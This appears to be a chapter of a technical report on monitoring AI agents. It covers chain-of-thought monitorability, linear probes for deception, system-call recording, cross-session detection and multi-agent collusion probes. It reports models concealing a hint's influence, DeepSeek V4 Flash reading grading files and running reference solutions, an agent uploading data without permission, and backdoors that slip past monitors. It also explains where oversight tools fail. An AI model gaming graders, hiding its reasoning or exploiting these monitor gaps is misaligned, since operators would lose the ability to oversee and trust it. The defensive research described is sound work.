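Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this idea on models whose number of loops they could change. They gave the models questions along with a user's guess, which was the correct answer, and told them not to reveal the guess's influence. The monitor then looked for evidence of it in the reasoning. On three of the eight tasks, extra loops made that evidence harder to find. These are the results for the smaller of two models:

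| Task | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 → 8 loops | Average tokens generated, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54% → 49% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52% → 59% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64% → 57% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

Shorter reasoning can't explain these declines, because the outputs grew slightly longer. With more loops, the models more often treated the guess as a check on their own work or didn't mention it. CoT monitorability changed little on the other five tasks.

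A separate looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, was no harder to monitor than six ordinary models of similar size or depth. It averaged 78.8 per cent under the same instruction, and the other models' averages ranged from 66.2 to 79.3 per cent. The models also differed in training data and ability, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

The study's score is more lenient than g-mean². It divides the share of relevant runs that the monitor flags by the share that the hint must account for, and caps the result at 100 per cent. In the earlier example, the hint had to account for two-thirds of the relevant runs, so a monitor that flagged half of them would score 75 per cent. A monitor that flagged every run would score 100 per cent, because the formula doesn't penalise false alarms.

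The researchers also ran each question only four times in each condition and kept those with any positive effect, a rule that Guan and colleagues abandoned. If a model answers correctly half the time with or without the guess, four runs in each condition will appear to show a benefit about 36 per cent of the time. This affects the comparison between different models most. The loop experiment is less affected because a question had to show a positive effect at all three loop depths tested, which would happen by chance only about 5 per cent of the time.

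These models are small, so the results are weak evidence about whether looping affects Astra, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra uses looping. The company is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it doesn't say the same about monitorability as a whole.

### When the operator never receives the reasoning

All these CoT results are for monitors that get the original text. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI usually get a summary at most, and a summary can't contain more evidence than the reasoning it came from. Their view is therefore much closer to action-only than to all-messages, even when their logs have a field called "reasoning".

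The same restriction limits independent checks. In its 2025 comparison, OpenAI used outside models whose full reasoning was available, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a version of Astra with visible reasoning for two days. It couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 when it compared how often the models' reasoning mentioned being tested.

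Companies don't report consistently on whether their models' reasoning is faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report evaluations of faithfulness but use different methods. Google DeepMind discusses the subject in separate research and doesn't systematically include such evaluations in its safety framework reports.

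An operator can avoid these limits by running an open-weight model herself. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, Beam, built for coding and other agent tasks. Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about 250 gigabytes even at four bits each, so this option is realistic mainly for organisations with substantial hardware.

### Reading the activations

A *linear probe* is a simple detector that works on activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results:

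score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at one point in the network, and b is a constant. This has the same form as the weighted sum that combined tool calls, reply length and network traffic in the earlier example, but a probe may combine thousands of numbers. To build one, researchers do the following:

1. Collect examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers.
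2. Run the model on each example and save the activations from a chosen layer.
3. Find weights that give high scores to one label and low scores to the other, usually by logistic regression.
4. Set a threshold using normal data, at a false positive rate the operator can accept.

If training produced weights of 2 and −1 for two activations, values of 0.9 and 0.2 would score 1.6, and values of 0.1 and 0.5 would score −0.3. In use, the probe typically scores each token and averages the scores over the response.

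Activations show how a model processed a conversation, which a text monitor can't work out without the model's weights. They add no facts about the conversation itself, because the context and the weights determine them. Monitoring activations may help detect deliberate underperformance, where the visible output is just a wrong answer.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They then tested the probes on more realistic simulations, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time. With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false positive rate on ordinary conversations, the best probe caught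 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

That false positive rate applies to conversations unrelated to deception. Honest discussions of fraud or secrecy might set off more false alarms, because a probe can learn to respond to the topic of deception as well as to deceptive behaviour. The researchers considered the probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

Probes also need little compute because the model has already computed the activations they use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations that could lead to serious harm. The probes worked well on real-world data that differed from their training examples, and they performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors while using roughly a millionth of the compute.

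In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues report a harder change of conditions: existing probes performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 20 revealing tokens each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a 200-token response but only 0.005 in a 20,000-token record.

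An operator could use the highest token score instead, but false alarms then become more likely as records get longer. If one normal token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, and tokens behave independently, the chance of a false alarm is 2 per cent for a 200-token response and 86 per cent for a 20,000-token record. Kramár and colleagues improved performance on long inputs with new ways of combining token scores, but they also needed varied training data to handle other changes. They got the best balance of accuracy and compute by pairing probes with a language-model classifier, which resembles the low-compute gate and higher-compute auditor described earlier.

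These results support activation monitoring as a practical option, but they don't show that it can replace CoT monitoring for a model like Astra. A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect and returns only a score, whereas a reviewer can read reasoning text, which can reveal a plan that nobody anticipated. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

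### Does the reasoning have to be faithful?

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists three ways this can fail. The model may justify an answer it has already reached, use the text as a working aid that doesn't describe its computation, or encode meaning in the text in a way readers can't recognise. According to the paper, each one misleads a monitor.

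Guan and colleagues consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure. They give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it. In their account, the relevant information must be present and the monitor must be able to understand it, but the monitor doesn't need a complete record of the computation.

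Experiments in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) support the distinction between faithfulness and monitorability. The paper examined models trained to reason more briefly. It measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning predicted a model's answers to related questions, and monitorability by whether the reasoning revealed an influence on the answer. The training mostly reduced faithfulness but mostly preserved monitorability. Where monitorability fell, it fell more in models whose reasoning had shortened more.

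Another argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning, even when it is imperfect, is that some tasks are too difficult for the model to complete without writing its steps down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) focuses on this case. If a harmful action requires reasoning, a model is monitorable only if its chain of thought includes the incriminating part in a form that a monitor can read. The paper measures this partly by *coverage*, or whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final output.

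However, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can fail even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such failures, so they can't all be explained by the model justifying an answer it had already reached. A model may write down a calculation it needs but not mention what led it to choose that calculation. The study used only benign behaviours, and its method doesn't test for false alarms, so a model could get a perfect score by naming every possible influence, including those that had no effect.

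How much faithfulness an operator needs therefore depends on what she wants to know. A partial plan that mentions deleting a file may be enough to predict whether an agent will delete it. But to establish why the agent recommended one treatment over another, she needs its reasoning to be faithful about the factor that mattered. Astra's reasoning in the patient-opinion task is not faithful in this way, though it may be readable and medically sensible.

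A chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence that a run is clean when the monitor's true positive rate is lower. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's runs contain a hidden influence, and the monitor has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If its true positive rate is 80 per cent, a run that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of containing the influence. If the model starts leaving more out of its reasoning and the true positive rate falls to 40 per cent, that chance rises to nearly 7 per cent, although the passing runs look no different to the operator.

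## What an agent's own log leaves out

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention something that influenced its decision, an operator can still check what the agent did. Operators usually look at the *trajectory*, in which the agent's own software records reasoning steps, actions and tool results. The trajectory leaves out much of what a program does between receiving the agent's request and replying to it.

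### One command, many events

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to find the fabricated references in a bibliography and write their titles to a file. The agent had a *skill*, a folder of instructions and scripts that developers supply to guide an agent through a type of task. The instructions were to search Google Scholar and PubMed, look up each reference's DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) in the Crossref database, and run a validation script.

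The researchers compared the trajectory with a separate recording of what happened on the computer. When the agent ran a short program to look up seven titles, the trajectory contains a single action, while the recording shows 35 connections to Crossref. Later, the agent ran the skill's Google Scholar script, which failed because some software was missing. The trajectory contains the command and an error message. The recording also shows that the script contacted no host and opened none of the task's files, so it never searched for anything.

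The smallest unit of a trajectory is one action. If a helper script reads 20 files and contacts three hosts, the trajectory contains only the command and whatever the script prints. The agent's software usually writes this entry, so the model can't easily omit a tool call. But the software depends on the script's output for everything that happens after the call. A script that deleted a folder and printed "finished" would leave the same entry as one that only printed "finished". Bühler and colleagues therefore treat a trajectory as the agent's own account, which is reliable evidence only if the agent cooperates.

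*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much evidence is lost between a program and the model that called it. The researchers ran agent tasks designed to trigger 52 known security flaws in open-source software that agents' tools use. In 51 cases the flaw had a real effect, such as letting a program read a file outside its permitted folder.

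| Furthest point at which researchers could identify the effect | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The content that the model received | 32 | 63% |
| The tool's reply, before the agent's software processed it | 15 | 29% |
| The running program or the resources it changed | 4 | 8% |

A monitor that read only what the model read would have had evidence of 32 effects, while one that also read the unprocessed tool replies would have had evidence of 47. For nine of the 15 additional effects, the agent's software had removed or replaced the revealing text. For the other six, it had converted an image or attachment into a form that no longer contained the evidence.

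Because Ji and colleagues chose inputs that would trigger the flaws, these shares don't show how often evidence disappears in ordinary use. The researchers also knew which flaw they were looking for, and a monitor without that knowledge might overlook some of the 32 effects visible to the model.

### Recording the machine

AgentSpy runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. Recording begins after the software has set up the task and ends before it copies out the results. The agent needs no changes. As long as the agent can't tamper with the recorder, nothing the model writes about itself affects the record.

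The record omits frequent system calls that don't name a program, file or host, such as requests for memory. It shows that a program opened a file, but not how much of it the program read. AgentSpy summarises each run as a list of the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each.

Bühler and colleagues use these records for two kinds of analysis. A *conformance analysis* measures whether the agent did what it should during a run, such as following the developers' guidance. It gives a score because a task may have several acceptable solutions. The run must end before this analysis can establish that the agent failed to do something. A *safety analysis* checks for actions the agent must never take, such as opening a private key, and a single system call is enough to raise an alarm.

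An operator needs to check both whether an agent followed its guidance and whether it broke any prohibitions. An agent may ignore its guidance without breaking a prohibition, or may break several by following a malicious skill.

The conformance analysis includes a measure of how consistently an agent behaves. For each type of resource, it converts the counts into proportions and compares two runs, a and b:

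similarity = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b)

Here pₐ and p_b are a resource's proportions in the two runs, and each sum covers every resource of that type. Suppose one run makes ten connections to Crossref and two to OpenAlex, another database of publications, and a second run makes five to each. The proportions are 5/6 and 1/6 in the first run and 1/2 each in the second. The smaller proportions for each database add up to 2/3 and the larger ones to 4/3, so the similarity is (2/3) / (4/3) = 0.5. AgentSpy averages the results for commands, files and hosts.

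The researchers had three models run each of 77 tasks three times. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, sets of runs of the same task were more similar than sets that included another task's runs. The test was fairly easy because the other task was always the one whose skill instructions differed most.

The measure is more useful for finding runs to inspect. In the bibliography task, two of the three runs had a command similarity of 0.67 to each other, and the third had a similarity of 0.36 to each of them. All three passed the task's nine tests. In the third run, the agent tried general search engines, then concluded that three references were fabricated because their DOIs looked suspicious and Crossref had no close match for their titles. The answer was correct, but the agent had never checked the DOIs as the skill required.

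### Behaviour behind a passing result

Bühler and colleagues then examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed their tests. Two of the researchers independently looked for two kinds of behaviour in AgentSpy's summaries and agreed in almost every case.

| Behaviour in at least one of the three runs | Combinations | Share of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 | 18% |
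| Reading the benchmark's grading files (included above) | 6 | 7% |
| Reaching the result without the developers' guidance | 15 | 17% |

All six cases of reading the grading files involved DeepSeek V4 Flash. In two cases, the model ran the benchmark's reference solution instead of working out the answer, which a test of the final result can't detect.

Some of the other labels are debatable. The researchers counted the DuckDuckGo search in the bibliography task as unrelated activity, though many people would consider a web search a reasonable way to check a reference. They also counted guidance as unused when an agent read the main instructions but ignored some of the supporting files.

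These percentages show what the tests missed, but some of that behaviour was visible in the trajectories. The DuckDuckGo search, for example, appears there as an ordinary command. The study doesn't count how many cases a careful reader of the trajectories would have missed, so it doesn't establish how often system-level recording is necessary.

### The attack that broke no rule

To test the safety analysis, the researchers used simulated attacks in which a skill contained a harmful script. They took one case from each of five categories and ran it five times with an instruction to use the script and five times without, for a total of 50 runs. AgentSpy's rules covered four kinds of behaviour:

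- reading passwords, keys and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges
- contacting hosts that aren't on an approved list

The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of the 50 runs, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of those, a true positive rate of 78 per cent. It raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs, but with so few runs, the actual false positive rate could still be about 9 per cent.

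AgentSpy caught every completed case of data theft, data destruction, denial of service and malware. It missed all four completed cases of the fifth category, backdoors, which are changes that cause harm only if a later action uses them. The agent made these changes inside its permitted workspace, and they caused no network traffic during the run, so they didn't match any rule.

The agent had to make system calls to change the file, so AgentSpy was monitoring the right activity. Its rules couldn't distinguish the change from legitimate work, because the same change is normal in some tasks. Bühler and colleagues suggest adding a rule for tasks in which an agent has no reason to make that change. That requires someone to know the task's purpose, which the system calls don't show.

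The overall TPR also depends on the mix of attacks. If half of the completed attacks had been backdoors, the same rules would have had a TPR of only 50%. Each category contained a single case, so "four of five categories" means four particular attacks, which may not represent their categories.

### Effects without a purpose

A record of system calls therefore has the opposite gap from a trajectory, because it shows effects on the machine but not why they happened. In September 2026, as Bühler and colleagues recount, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had uploaded data to a public website without permission, just to get a link it could cite. A system-call record of the upload could look the same as a record of data theft. Either would justify an alarm, but an operator would need the agent's messages to tell which had occurred and decide how to respond.

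*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tries to connect the two kinds of evidence. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these programs copy the agent's messages to its language model before they are encrypted and the model's replies after they are decrypted. Others record system events from the agent and its descendant processes. Developers don't have to change the agent to use either.

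AgentSight links a model's reply to later events in three ways:

- It uses process ancestry to trace a program back through the programs that started it to the agent.
- It looks for events that closely follow the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- It checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the reply also appear in the system events.

Suppose a model asks to run a script called report.py, and 200 milliseconds later a descendant process of the agent starts a program with that name. The ancestry, timing and file name all suggest that the request led to the program. If the program then opens a customer database, a reviewer can trace that access to the request for a report and ask whether the report needed the data.

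A second language model reviews the combined record and explains anything that looks inconsistent with the agent's goal. The record may still lack the agent's original reasoning, because AgentSight can copy only what the provider of the agent's model sends.

The evidence that AgentSight detects problems comes from three case studies. In the first, an agent read a web page containing hidden instructions and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the reviewing model gave the record a high attack score. In the second, AgentSight identified an agent that kept repeating a failed tool call. In the third, it found delays among six coding agents waiting for access to the same files. These cases show that the combined record can be useful, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure true or false positive rates.

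### When a link is wrong

Links based on names and timing can be mistaken, especially when the record has gaps. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) studied this with a tool that links an agent's command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. This rule avoids a guess when several processes fit, but it doesn't help when the right process is missing from the record. In a controlled test, Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one similar process. The tool could then link the command to the wrong process, because it was the only one that seemed to fit.

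Recorders that check the machine at intervals can easily leave such gaps. When ExecWeave's collector checked every 500 milliseconds, it detected a process lasting about 263 milliseconds in 13 of 30 runs and one lasting about 16 milliseconds in none. These results are roughly what the timing alone would produce, since a process that lasts half as long as the interval has about an even chance of being caught by a check. AgentSpy and AgentSight respond to individual system events, so they avoid this gap.

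A correct record can still fail to link an agent's action to its effect if the effect comes much later. For example, an agent might change the settings of a backup program that the operating system starts every night. The backup program isn't descended from the agent's process, and it runs hours after AgentSight's time window has closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies delayed effects and unrelated processes as the main weaknesses of AgentSight's approach.

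### Following influence through files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this gap by attaching labels to processes and files inside the kernel. A label shows that something may have been influenced by the agent. It spreads by four rules:

1. A process that starts another process passes on its label.
2. A labelled process that writes to a file labels the file.
3. A process that reads a labelled file receives the label.
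4. A labelled process that ends passes its label to the process that started it.

In the backup example, the agent's change would label the settings file, and the backup program would receive the label when it read the file that night. The label would link the program to the agent's change regardless of when the program runs or which process starts it.

In one scripted test, an independent program read a file that the agent's script had written. Agent-Warden recovered the expected chain in all 120 runs, 30 on each of two machines with each of two versions of the software. Langfuse, which logs model and tool calls from inside an application, recorded the agent's part but not the later read.

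This shows that the rules work as designed in that scenario, but not that the labels are accurate in everyday use. The fourth rule is designed to label a parent process even if the parent never used the child's output. Labels can also spread too widely. If an agent edited a file that every program on the machine reads, every program could be labeled, and the labels would no longer help an operator find the agent's effects. Cui and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. Agent-Warden also loses file labels when the machine restarts, and it doesn't track every way programs exchange data.

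Agent-Warden doesn't read the model's messages, so its labels show influence but not purpose. Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe gives each new prompt its own label, so an operator can trace a later effect back to a particular exchange with the model. It linked a delayed effect to its source in two case studies, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it adds a false link or misses a real one.

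### The cost of recording

| System | What the researchers ran | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpy | 12 agent tasks, ten times with and without recording | No significant difference |
| AgentSight | 3 coding-agent tasks | 2.9% on average (0.4% to 4.9%) |
| AgentSight, in Bao and colleagues' test | 3 similar tasks | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | The same 3 tasks | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Bursts of process and file operations | 0.2% to 3.5% |
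| ExecWeave | Programs with many file operations and child processes | 62% to 409% |

AgentSpy's result doesn't rule out that recording slowed the agent, because the running time of the same agent on the same task varied so much that ten runs could reveal only a large slowdown. Agents also spend much of their time waiting for a model to reply, which can make the time added by recording look small as a share of the total.

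ExecWeave's highest overhead came from a program that took less than a tenth of a second without recording, so most of the added time went to starting the recorder. But recording also added 62 per cent to the running time of a program that normally took about four seconds. Agent-Warden's test, like ExecWeave's, involved no waiting for a model, and its overhead stayed below 4 per cent. The high overhead therefore seems to come from ExecWeave's method of recording, and an operator needn't expect it from every system-level monitor.

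### Where the recording stops

Bühler and colleagues call AgentSpy's evidence complete at the operating system boundary. Within the virtual machine, that is reasonable for the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the hosts it contacts. But agents often do their most important work outside the virtual machine.

Wong and Chen point out that local recording covers only the local machine. When an agent uses a hosted model or a remote tool, the operator can record the request and the network connection, but she can't see the remote programs or the files they open unless the company running those programs shares its records.

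The refund agent described earlier mainly changes an order database or a payment system. If those are remote services, a list of system calls and hosts would show a connection to the payment service whether the agent refunded the right order, refunded the wrong one or only looked up a balance. The trajectory would at least contain the order number and the requested action. System-level recording is therefore most useful for agents that run programs and edit files on the operator's own machine, such as coding agents. For an agent that works mainly through remote services, the trajectory may be more informative, even though it can't prove that the service did what it reported.

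Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, the protocol has no built-in audit trail by default. A company can log the calls its agent makes, but MCP doesn't guarantee a matching record on the tool's side.

Inspecting a remote tool before using it can also be difficult. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 public MCP servers in June 2025 and reached 76. Of these, 63 required a login to list their tools, and six connections failed later. Sohail could scan only the remaining seven for hidden instructions and found none.

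The share of servers that required a login, 83 per cent, depends heavily on the sample. Most of the servers came from one commercial registry, where 53 of the 56 reachable servers required a login, compared with ten of 20 from the official registry. An operator with an account could have inspected more servers than Sohail did, but his scan covered only the names and descriptions of the servers' tools. Even with an account, an operator can't confirm from a tool's description what the server does with her agent's requests.

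## When the evidence is split between sessions, agents and organisations

Even if a remote service kept a perfect record of every request, its log and the operator's log might each look normal, and only someone who compared the two logs could find the fault. The same problem arises when one person spreads a project over many conversations with a model, or when several agents share a task.

### Two normal logs and one anomaly

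Suppose a shop has one agent that changes customers' bank details and another that issues refunds. In a normal week, 10 per cent of customers change their details and 10 per cent get a refund. The two events are independent, so 1 per cent of customers have both. Someone then starts diverting refunds to new bank accounts. For simplicity, assume the two events now always occur together and each remains as common as before.

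| What happened to the customer | Normal week | During the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Details changed and refund issued | 1% | 10% |
| Details changed only | 9% | 0% |
| Refund issued only | 9% | 0% |
| Neither | 81% | 90% |

In both conditions, the first agent's log contains a change for 10 per cent of customers, and the second agent's log contains a refund for 10 per cent. The total variation distance between the conditions is therefore zero for either log alone, so no detector with access to only one log can do better than chance.

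When the two logs are combined, the distance is 18 percentage points and the KL divergence is about 0.33 per customer. A CUSUM detector set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 customers would need about 28 customers to detect the diversion. But it would have to match each change to the refund for the same customer. If the two agents use different customer numbers, an operator who has both logs may still be unable to pair the events.

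Most real anomalies probably leave some trace in each log. The usual problem is that each trace is too weak to justify an alarm.

### Adding up evidence from many sessions

Suppose a model provider wants to find accounts whose users are working towards something harmful. One kind of question appears in 80 per cent of those accounts' sessions and in 20 per cent of everyone else's. A monitor that judged each session alone and flagged the question would have a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent, so it would raise 200,000 false alarms in a million ordinary sessions.

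A monitor that keeps the whole sequence can do much better. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a family of sequential tests that fits this case. The provider gives each account a score and does the following:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each session, multiply it by the likelihood ratio. This is 80/20 = 4 if the question appeared and 20/80 = 0.25 if it didn't.
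3. Raise an alarm if the score ever reaches 1/α, where α is the largest share of ordinary accounts that the provider is willing to flag.

An ordinary account's score has an expected value of 1 after every session, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. Under Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that a non-negative score with this property ever reaches a is at most 1/a. This bound holds however many sessions the account has and however often the provider checks.

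With α at one in 10,000, the alarm sounds once sessions with the question outnumber sessions without it by seven, because 4⁷ (16,384) exceeds 10,000. A harmful account triggers the alarm after about 12 sessions on average.

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but an ordinary account that stays open long enough will still eventually cause one. The test above limits the chance of a false alarm over the account's whole life. However, it doesn't reset to zero as CUSUM does, so it can be slow to detect a change in behaviour. An account that turns harmful after 20 ordinary sessions would need about 32 more sessions on average to reach the threshold. Rose and colleagues point to CUSUM and a newer group of methods called e-detectors for changes of this kind.

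The 20 per cent figure is also an average, so it does not show how people differ. Everyone could be asking the question in one session out of five, or one person in five, perhaps a toxicologist, could be asking it every time. In the second case the test would flag every toxicologist after seven sessions, because the guarantee holds only if each ordinary account behaves like the average.

### What a provider can link

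None of this works unless the provider knows which sessions belong together, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't even reliably tell which API requests belonged to the same session. A person may also use more than one provider. If the 12 sessions were split evenly among three companies, each would see only four, so no company's score could exceed 4⁴, or 256, and none would raise an alarm.

Deleting old data has a similar effect. Suppose a provider had to erase everything about a session, including its contribution to the score, after 30 days. An account with one session a week would never have more than five sessions on record, so its score could not exceed 1,024.

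A provider could reduce the conflict with privacy by deleting the text and keeping a single score for each account, because the test needs only the current score to process the next session. But that score would describe a particular person's suspected behaviour, so privacy rules might still apply to it, and a reviewer who received an alarm would have no text to check it against.

### Treating agents and messages as a graph

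Inside one company's system, the operator can usually link the records of different agents. She then needs a way to judge them together.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, represent a run as a graph. Each agent or tool is a node, and each message or tool call is a directed edge with a time and its content. Before the system starts, the monitor builds a graph of every permitted interaction from the system's configuration. During a run, it builds a second graph of the interactions that take place. It then looks for anomalies at three levels:

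- **Nodes:** an agent acts outside its role, or a tool returns something inconsistent with its description.
- **Edges:** a message contains hidden instructions or changes the parameters of a task without authority.
- **Paths:** a chain of interactions matches a known pattern of harm, although each step may be harmless by itself.

A language model drafts a list of harmful paths from the agents' roles and permissions, and security experts revise it. When a run matches a path on the list, the monitor rechecks that path's nodes and edges with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong with any single step, it passes the case to a person.

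In one of two case studies, agents sort incoming email, summarise it and send replies. He et al. tested two attacks and detected both. The attacks followed routes through the graph that legitimate email also follows, so the path alone could not have distinguished them. The monitor also had to examine the messages and the arguments of the tool calls, such as the recipient of a reply. Here the monitor uses the graph mainly to determine which steps to judge together.

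In the second case study, the monitor traced an attack through several agents in Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. The case studies cover only a few chosen attacks, so they can't be used to estimate a true positive rate or a false positive rate. The design also assumes that the monitor has privileged access to every agent's trace and has not been compromised.

### Combining text with system measurements

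*SentinelAgent* relies on language models to interpret behaviour, which takes time and computing power. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller neural networks called autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal runs reconstructs unusual runs much less accurately than normal ones, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

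*LumiMAS* has three detectors. The first reads measurements of each agent's execution, such as its duration and the number of tokens and tools used. The second reads the text that the agents' models produce, after another network converts each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Both process the whole run in order. The third takes the compressed versions that the first two produce and learns which combinations are normal.

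The third detector addresses the problem in the refund example. An agent might normally use 500 tokens to summarise a short email and 5,000 to summarise a long report. If it spends 5,000 tokens on a short email, the combination is unusual even though the text and the token count are each normal. However, the third detector works only from the compressed versions, so it can't recover the detail that connects text to activity if the first two autoencoders discard it.

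Solomon and colleagues tested the system on seven applications and found it effective at detecting failures, classifying them and tracing their causes. They acknowledge that it doesn't focus on verification failures, in which agents fail to check whether their result is right. The system assumes that a failure makes the agents' activity or text look abnormal, but both may look normal when the answer is wrong.

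### Fatal errors that look normal

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, September 2026) tested that assumption. In the benchmark, teams of agents solve simulated escape rooms. The agents choose a puzzle, read a clue, solve a mathematical or coding problem, use a tool and apply the result. The program that generates each room has the right outcome of every step, so it can label each action as correct or faulty without a human or a language model.

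The researchers ran 200 rooms with five language models, which produced 5,200 traces. They compared 25 detectors on a subset of 17,180 actions, of which about 20 per cent were faulty. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty action higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| What the detector learned from | Best result | AUROC |
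|---|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma 4 language models as judges | 0.54–0.60 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, a graph-based method | 0.70 |
| Labels for 5% of the faulty actions | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Labels for all actions | XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.88 |

Labels matter more here than in ordinary tabular data. The gap between the best detectors with full labels and with none is about 0.28, compared with about 0.20 in an earlier tabular benchmark. Modelling the agents as a graph does not guarantee good detection, since TAM, another graph-based method, scored only 0.42.

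Ma and colleagues call a faulty action *silent* if the agents still solved the puzzle and *loud* if they failed it. Between 8 and 30 per cent of faults were silent, depending on the model. For detectors that had no examples of faults, loud faults were often harder to detect than silent ones, even though loud faults do more damage. A wrong number in the right format, for example, can cause the agents to fail the puzzle but still look normal in the log.

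Badly formatted output doesn't explain this result, because the researchers excluded silent formatting errors from the comparison. The type of action might explain part of it, since every fault in the final step was loud and every fault in choosing a puzzle was silent. With labelled examples, the ranking reversed, and fully supervised detectors reached 0.80 to 0.88 on loud faults. Language-model judges did about equally well on loud and silent faults.

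When one fault led to others, detectors were slightly worse at catching the first than at catching similar isolated faults. They did better in the middle of a chain, where the detection rate of supervised methods was 12 percentage points higher. An alarm may therefore arrive after the original mistake has spread, and the operator needs the earlier records to find where it began.

These faults are honest mistakes in an artificial game, and a 20 per cent share is much higher than most operators would tolerate. The comparison between detectors is more informative than the absolute scores, but it also varied with the system under observation. The AUROC of one Gemma judge differed by 0.38 between traces from different models.

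### Probing several agents at once

Agents that cooperate against the operator's wishes may be harder to detect than mistakes. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that coordination may look identical to harmless interaction even to someone who sees every message. In that case the operator needs another way to observe the agents.

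Rose and colleagues apply a linear probe to each agent's activations and combine the probe scores into one score for the group. An agent's activations depend on its private instructions as well as its messages, so they can contain evidence that the messages lack.

The best way to combine them depends on how many agents are colluding, which the operator doesn't know. Suppose ten agents have independent probe scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one case, two of them collude and their mean scores rise by 3. In another, all ten collude and each mean rises by 1. These are the TPRs at an FPR of 1 per cent:

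| Rule | Two agents collude, strong signal | Ten agents collude, weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| Check one agent at random | 16% | 9% |
| Use the highest score | 72% | 17% |
| Use the average score | 33% | 80% |

The highest score works well for the pair, whose signals an average would dilute, but the average works better for the large group, in which no single agent stands out. One compromise is to calculate the evidence for every possible group and take the largest value, which statisticians call a *generalised likelihood-ratio test*. Another is to average the evidence over the groups. The number of possible groups of two or more grows quickly, from 1,013 among ten agents to over a million among 20. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength, and no single method performed best in all their experiments.

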